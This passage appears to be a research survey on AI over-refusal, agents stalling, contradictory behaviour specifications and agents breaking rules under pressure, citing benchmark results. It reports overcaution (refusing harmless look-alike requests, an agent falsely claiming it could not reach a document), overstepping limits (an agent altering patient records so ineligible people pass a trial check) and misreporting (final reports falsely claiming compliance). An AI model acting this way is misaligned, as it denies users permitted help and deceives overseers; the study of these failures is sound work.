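In a conversation, a model's earlier answers are part of its input, so they can affect its next answer. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models for exaggerated caution on 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. Each model saw the current prompt and up to four of its earlier responses. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% to 56% over the conversation, and Qwen2-VL's fell from just under 40% to 27%.

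The researchers attribute the decline in compliance to the models losing track of the context. Removing the earlier responses generally made compliance fall further and vary more, so those responses seem to have steadied the models' decisions rather than created a loop in which one refusal makes the next more likely.

In contrast, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models which at first refused a persistently hostile simulated user's harmful requests became much more likely to comply as the conversation went on. Their safety didn't recover when the user's messages became less openly hostile. The paper suggests that a model's earlier concessions may reinforce later ones, but notes that the results don't show that accumulated context is the only cause. Such a feedback loop would keep the model complying rather than make it alternate between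 complying and refusing, as chattering would.

A model's first refusal doesn't seem to commit it to refusing for the rest of the conversation. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users clarified what they wanted over several turns, and conversations that began with a flat refusal ended with harmfulness scores similar to those that began with partial help. The safety of the first answer still predicted the safety of the conversation as a whole.

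Agents that use tools take many steps per task, so feedback has more chances to affect what they do. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates for eight models in single replies and in multi-step tasks. The rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more in single replies, and the other four refused more in multi-step tasks. The two tests were built separately, so the comparison is rough.

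These results show drift, reinforcement or no consistent effect. They don't establish chattering, and averages over many conversations couldn't reveal it. If half the conversations went refuse, answer, refuse and the other half went answer, refuse, answer, the average refusal rate would be 50% at every turn. To detect chattering, a researcher would have to count the switches within each conversation.

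### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Over-refusal fits the definition of paralysis because a safe and useful answer exists. One cause is that training a model to refuse harmful prompts also teaches it to refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread through the model's gradients. Let f(x) be a score for how strongly the model favours refusing prompt x. To raise the score for a harmful prompt x, training moves the weights by η∇f(x), where η is the step size and ∇f(x) is the direction that raises the score fastest. The score for another prompt x′ then changes by about

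η ∇f(x′)·∇f(x).

If the two gradients have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, raising the harmful prompt's score by one point raises the other prompt's score by 0.8. Multiplier networks for robots had the same kind of problem with similar states.

Lu and colleagues measured this similarity for the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The similarity between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, such as "How to kill a python process", stayed high throughout refusal training, and refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt rose together.

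Before refusal training, their remedy adds a stage that uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes to push the model's internal representations of the two groups apart. Ordinary refusal training follows, on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless look-alikes answered on the OR-Bench test, and the second is the share of harmful prompts handled safely.

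| Model | Ordinary refusal training | Look-alikes added to the training data | Separation stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72%, 72% | 69%, 77% | 83%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34%, 95% | 53%, 95% | 71%, 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59%, 93% | 59%, 91% | 85%, 91% |

The extra stage doubled the share of look-alikes that Qwen2.5-7B answered and lowered its safety score by one point. It also somewhat reduced knowledge and answer quality. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and its answers won only 46% of comparisons with those of the ordinarily trained model.

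In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a harmful prompt that cause refusals to spread to harmless requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders before refusal training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

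That result is weak evidence about the phrases, because a model that sees only refusals in training does best by always refusing, much as a robot under a heavy enough penalty does best by staying parked. A second run is more informative because it put 80% of the weight on general instructions and helpful answers. The model still refused 71% of the remainders, though the rate fell to 45% as GPT-4o reworded them to be less and less like the originals.

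Xue and colleagues then turned the remainders into 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers. The table compares these examples with about 22,000 general instructions, with each set used as the harmless part of Llama 3's training data.

| Test | Before refusal training | General instructions | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmless look-alikes refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
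| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SorryBench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of mathematics problems, but the model still refused most of the difficult harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and it answered harmful prompts more often. The wording of the refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models complied with harmless look-alikes more often when their training responses gave reasons for declining but did not state a refusal.

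Neither Lu's nor Xue's training used a multiplier, so windup can't explain these refusals and PID control wouldn't fix them. The closest parallel among the robots is the safety critic that gave the crowded corridor and a quieter route nearly the same cost, since it also failed to distinguish a dangerous option from a safe one. Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their refusal rates don't show how often today's leading systems refuse.

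A separate filter can also cause over-refusal. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 refused harmless biology questions that Claude Sonnet 4 answered, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a classifier that Anthropic runs alongside Opus 4. A developer could confirm this from the classifier's log, as an engineer can check a safety filter's log when a robot stops. Retraining the model would not fix a refusal that comes from the classifier.

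### Agents that deliberate, stop or go in circles

An agent may also stall on a harmless task. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents fixing real software bugs. Some agents planned at length and did little, which the paper calls analysis paralysis. Some issued several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, and others gave up because they predicted failure without testing whether they were right. A language model scored about 3,900 runs from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from the computer. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs.

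The correlation between overthinking and failure doesn't show which causes the other, since an agent may reason more because it is already stuck. Stronger evidence came when OpenAI's o1 could call tools through a built-in format. Its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains such a large gain, because it helped much less on another benchmark. The model also scored higher for overthinking on its low-effort setting than on its high-effort one, so the amount of reasoning wasn't the problem.

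This behavior can occur without competing constraints. The agents had one goal, to fix the bug, and smaller models tended to overthink more, which suggests a lack of ability. Later examples are similar. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly concluded it couldn't reach an online document and returned a disclaimer without trying a single search.

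*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) deals with small, fast decision models that repeat the same action in the same situation. The model picks an action that looks good locally and, when nothing changes, picks it again. This resembles the livelock of two robots at a crossing, but it involves no second robot and no competing safety rule. The paper proposes detecting repeated situation-action pairs, then handing control to a larger language model. Some multi-robot systems similarly hand a deadlock to a planner, so the same kind of remedy can work for both problems even though their causes differ.

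A researcher can test whether a constraint is making an agent stall by removing the constraint and running the task again. If the agent then finishes, the constraint was probably the cause. If it still stalls, the cause is its ability, its tools or its training.

### Written rules that contradict each other

Developers also publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and these can contain rules that no single response can satisfy together. Zhang and colleagues searched for such cases automatically. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as task adherence and business optimisation, and had language models write more than 410,000 requests that set the two values against each other. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

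Disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on whichever of the two values their scores vary more. If six models scored 1 and six scored 5, it would be 2. More than 70,000 requests produced strong disagreement.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models judged the responses, including o3, which was also one of the five tested. On the requests that produced the most disagreement among the five, all five responses failed the check or got an "ambiguous" verdict 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% on requests with little disagreement. When very different responses all fail, the rules may be at fault. In one type of case, the specification required the model to assume good intentions and to avoid giving risky information, so refusing could break the first rule and answering could break the second.

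The judges often read the rules differently too. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and their overall kappa was only 0.42. Some failures may therefore come from vague wording rather than contradiction.

Incompatible limits make the multipliers grow without end in constrained training, but they have no comparable effect on a finished model. Given two contradictory rules, it writes an answer that usually breaks one of them, and its weights don't change. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement between different models, which doesn't show that any one model changes its answer when asked again. They suggest that ambiguous rules produce inconsistent training signals and leave each model room to develop its own preferences. A researcher could test whether one model's answers vary by giving it the same contradictory request many times, as Larsen did with harmful requests.

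Rules that don't contradict each other can still allow unhelpful caution. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed every response. The parked robot similarly meets its collision limit without being useful.

### Breaking rules to reach a target

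Openly breaking a rule is different from boundary gaming, in which the agent stays within the limit as measured. Both occur in tests of agents under pressure.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office tasks set in seven fictional organisations. In each task, the agent could fully reach the goal only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a bill that lacked a second signature. Within the rules, it could at best finish most of the work, then stop and report back. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another it appeared only in an internal document that the task referred to. In half of these runs, the instructions told the agent to see the task through, and software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives the average share of runs in which 12 open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3,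 broke the rule.

| Where the rule appeared | Ordinary run | Run with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Few of the violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the agent had displayed the rule before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such runs, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting.

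The instruction to finish seems to matter more than the extra attempts the agent gets when it is sent back to work. Extra attempts alone could raise the violation rate. If each had a 5% chance of a violation, seven independent attempts would have a 30% chance of at least one. But when Lee and colleagues ran a control in which the software resumed the agent with a bare notice and no instruction to continue, violations differed significantly from those in ordinary runs in only one of 24 comparisons. Half of the added violations also came before the software had sent the agent back. The instruction's effect is like that of putting more weight on reward.

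A model can also have a low violation rate because it lacks the ability to do the task. Lee and colleagues included a third version of each task in which the same action was allowed. The small model gpt-oss-20b acted least often in this version and often used no work tool, so it followed some of the rules only because it failed to do the task.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to boundary gaming. Agents work towards a numerical target in 40 scenarios, some of which have checks that an agent can pass without serving their purpose. In one run, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It altered the records of the other 25 people in the database to make them appear eligible, and they passed the check that was meant to exclude them.

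The current version of the benchmark covers 12 models, the newest from spring 2026. Four language models judged each run, and a run counted as a violation if their median score indicated intentional misconduct. Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models were at 25% or above. With only 40 scenarios, Claude's result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%.

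Every scenario had two versions, one that demanded that the agent meet the target and one that only described the target as desirable. Across the 473 pairs of completed runs, agents broke the constraints in 34% of runs when the target was demanded and 29% when it was described as desirable, so a direct order added little. Because both versions included a target, the benchmark can't show how often agents would have broken the constraints without one. The setting made a larger difference. On two nearly identical tasks that involved checking experimental results, the violation rate was 66.7% when the agent was preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when it was preparing a grant renewal.

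When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own runs, most of the models that had committed violations recognised at least 80% of those violations as unethical. Being able to recognise an action as wrong afterwards evidently doesn't prevent a model from taking it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) uses a finer scale, from justified refusal, to breaking a rule with a weak excuse, to openly overriding the rule.

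A second measurement problem is that counting violations from agents' own final reports would miss many of them. In a sample of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, Lee and colleagues found 60 reports that falsely claimed compliance and 67 that disclosed the violation. Most of the others described the action without calling it a violation.

The robots exploited gaps because training rewarded them for it. These benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show whether training rewarded similar behaviour or whether the models worked out a route to the target during the test. An OpenAI incident report from August 2026, cited by Lee and colleagues, provides some evidence that training plays a role. It describes agents trained to be persistent, which rarely gave up and increasingly used methods outside the permitted bounds on tasks they couldn't solve.

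The right response in these tests resembles a justified stop by a robot. The goal and the rule are incompatible, so the agent should follow the rule, do as much of the task as the rule allows and report what it could not finish. If a designer penalizes every unfinished task, the agent is penalized even when it responds this way.

### Changes from one version to the next

If developers overcorrected after each release, successive versions of a model would alternate between breaking rules and refusing too much. Li and colleagues tested older and newer versions of nine model families on the same scenarios. The table shows the share of runs with violations.

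| Family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT, 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| GLM, 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen large, 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2, 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax, M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Gemini Pro, 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen small, 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
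| Grok, 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |

Violation rates rose in four model families and fell in five, but only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than sampling error. Comparing two versions shows only one change, which isn't enough to identify a cycle. The test also counts only violations, so a fall could reflect better judgement or excessive caution. Evidence of overcorrection would have to include refusals of harmless requests across at least three versions, and a record of which complaints led the developer to make which changes.

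Companies that use a model can run a faster loop of the same kind by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions given to it before each task. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) observe that when people score prompts with fixed weights for each requirement, retuning the weights often replaces one violation with another. Their method gives each requirement, such as a limit on tool use or prompt length, its own multiplier and updates the multipliers as a language model rewrites the prompt. A version of CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of task and model, while no method with fixed weights did so in more than one.

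CAPO applies the primal-dual loop to a model whose weights never change, so delay and overshoot are possible here too. The success of the final prompts doesn't show whether the multipliers oscillated during optimization. However, CAPO keeps a pool of earlier prompts, so one bad rewrite need not undo previous progress.
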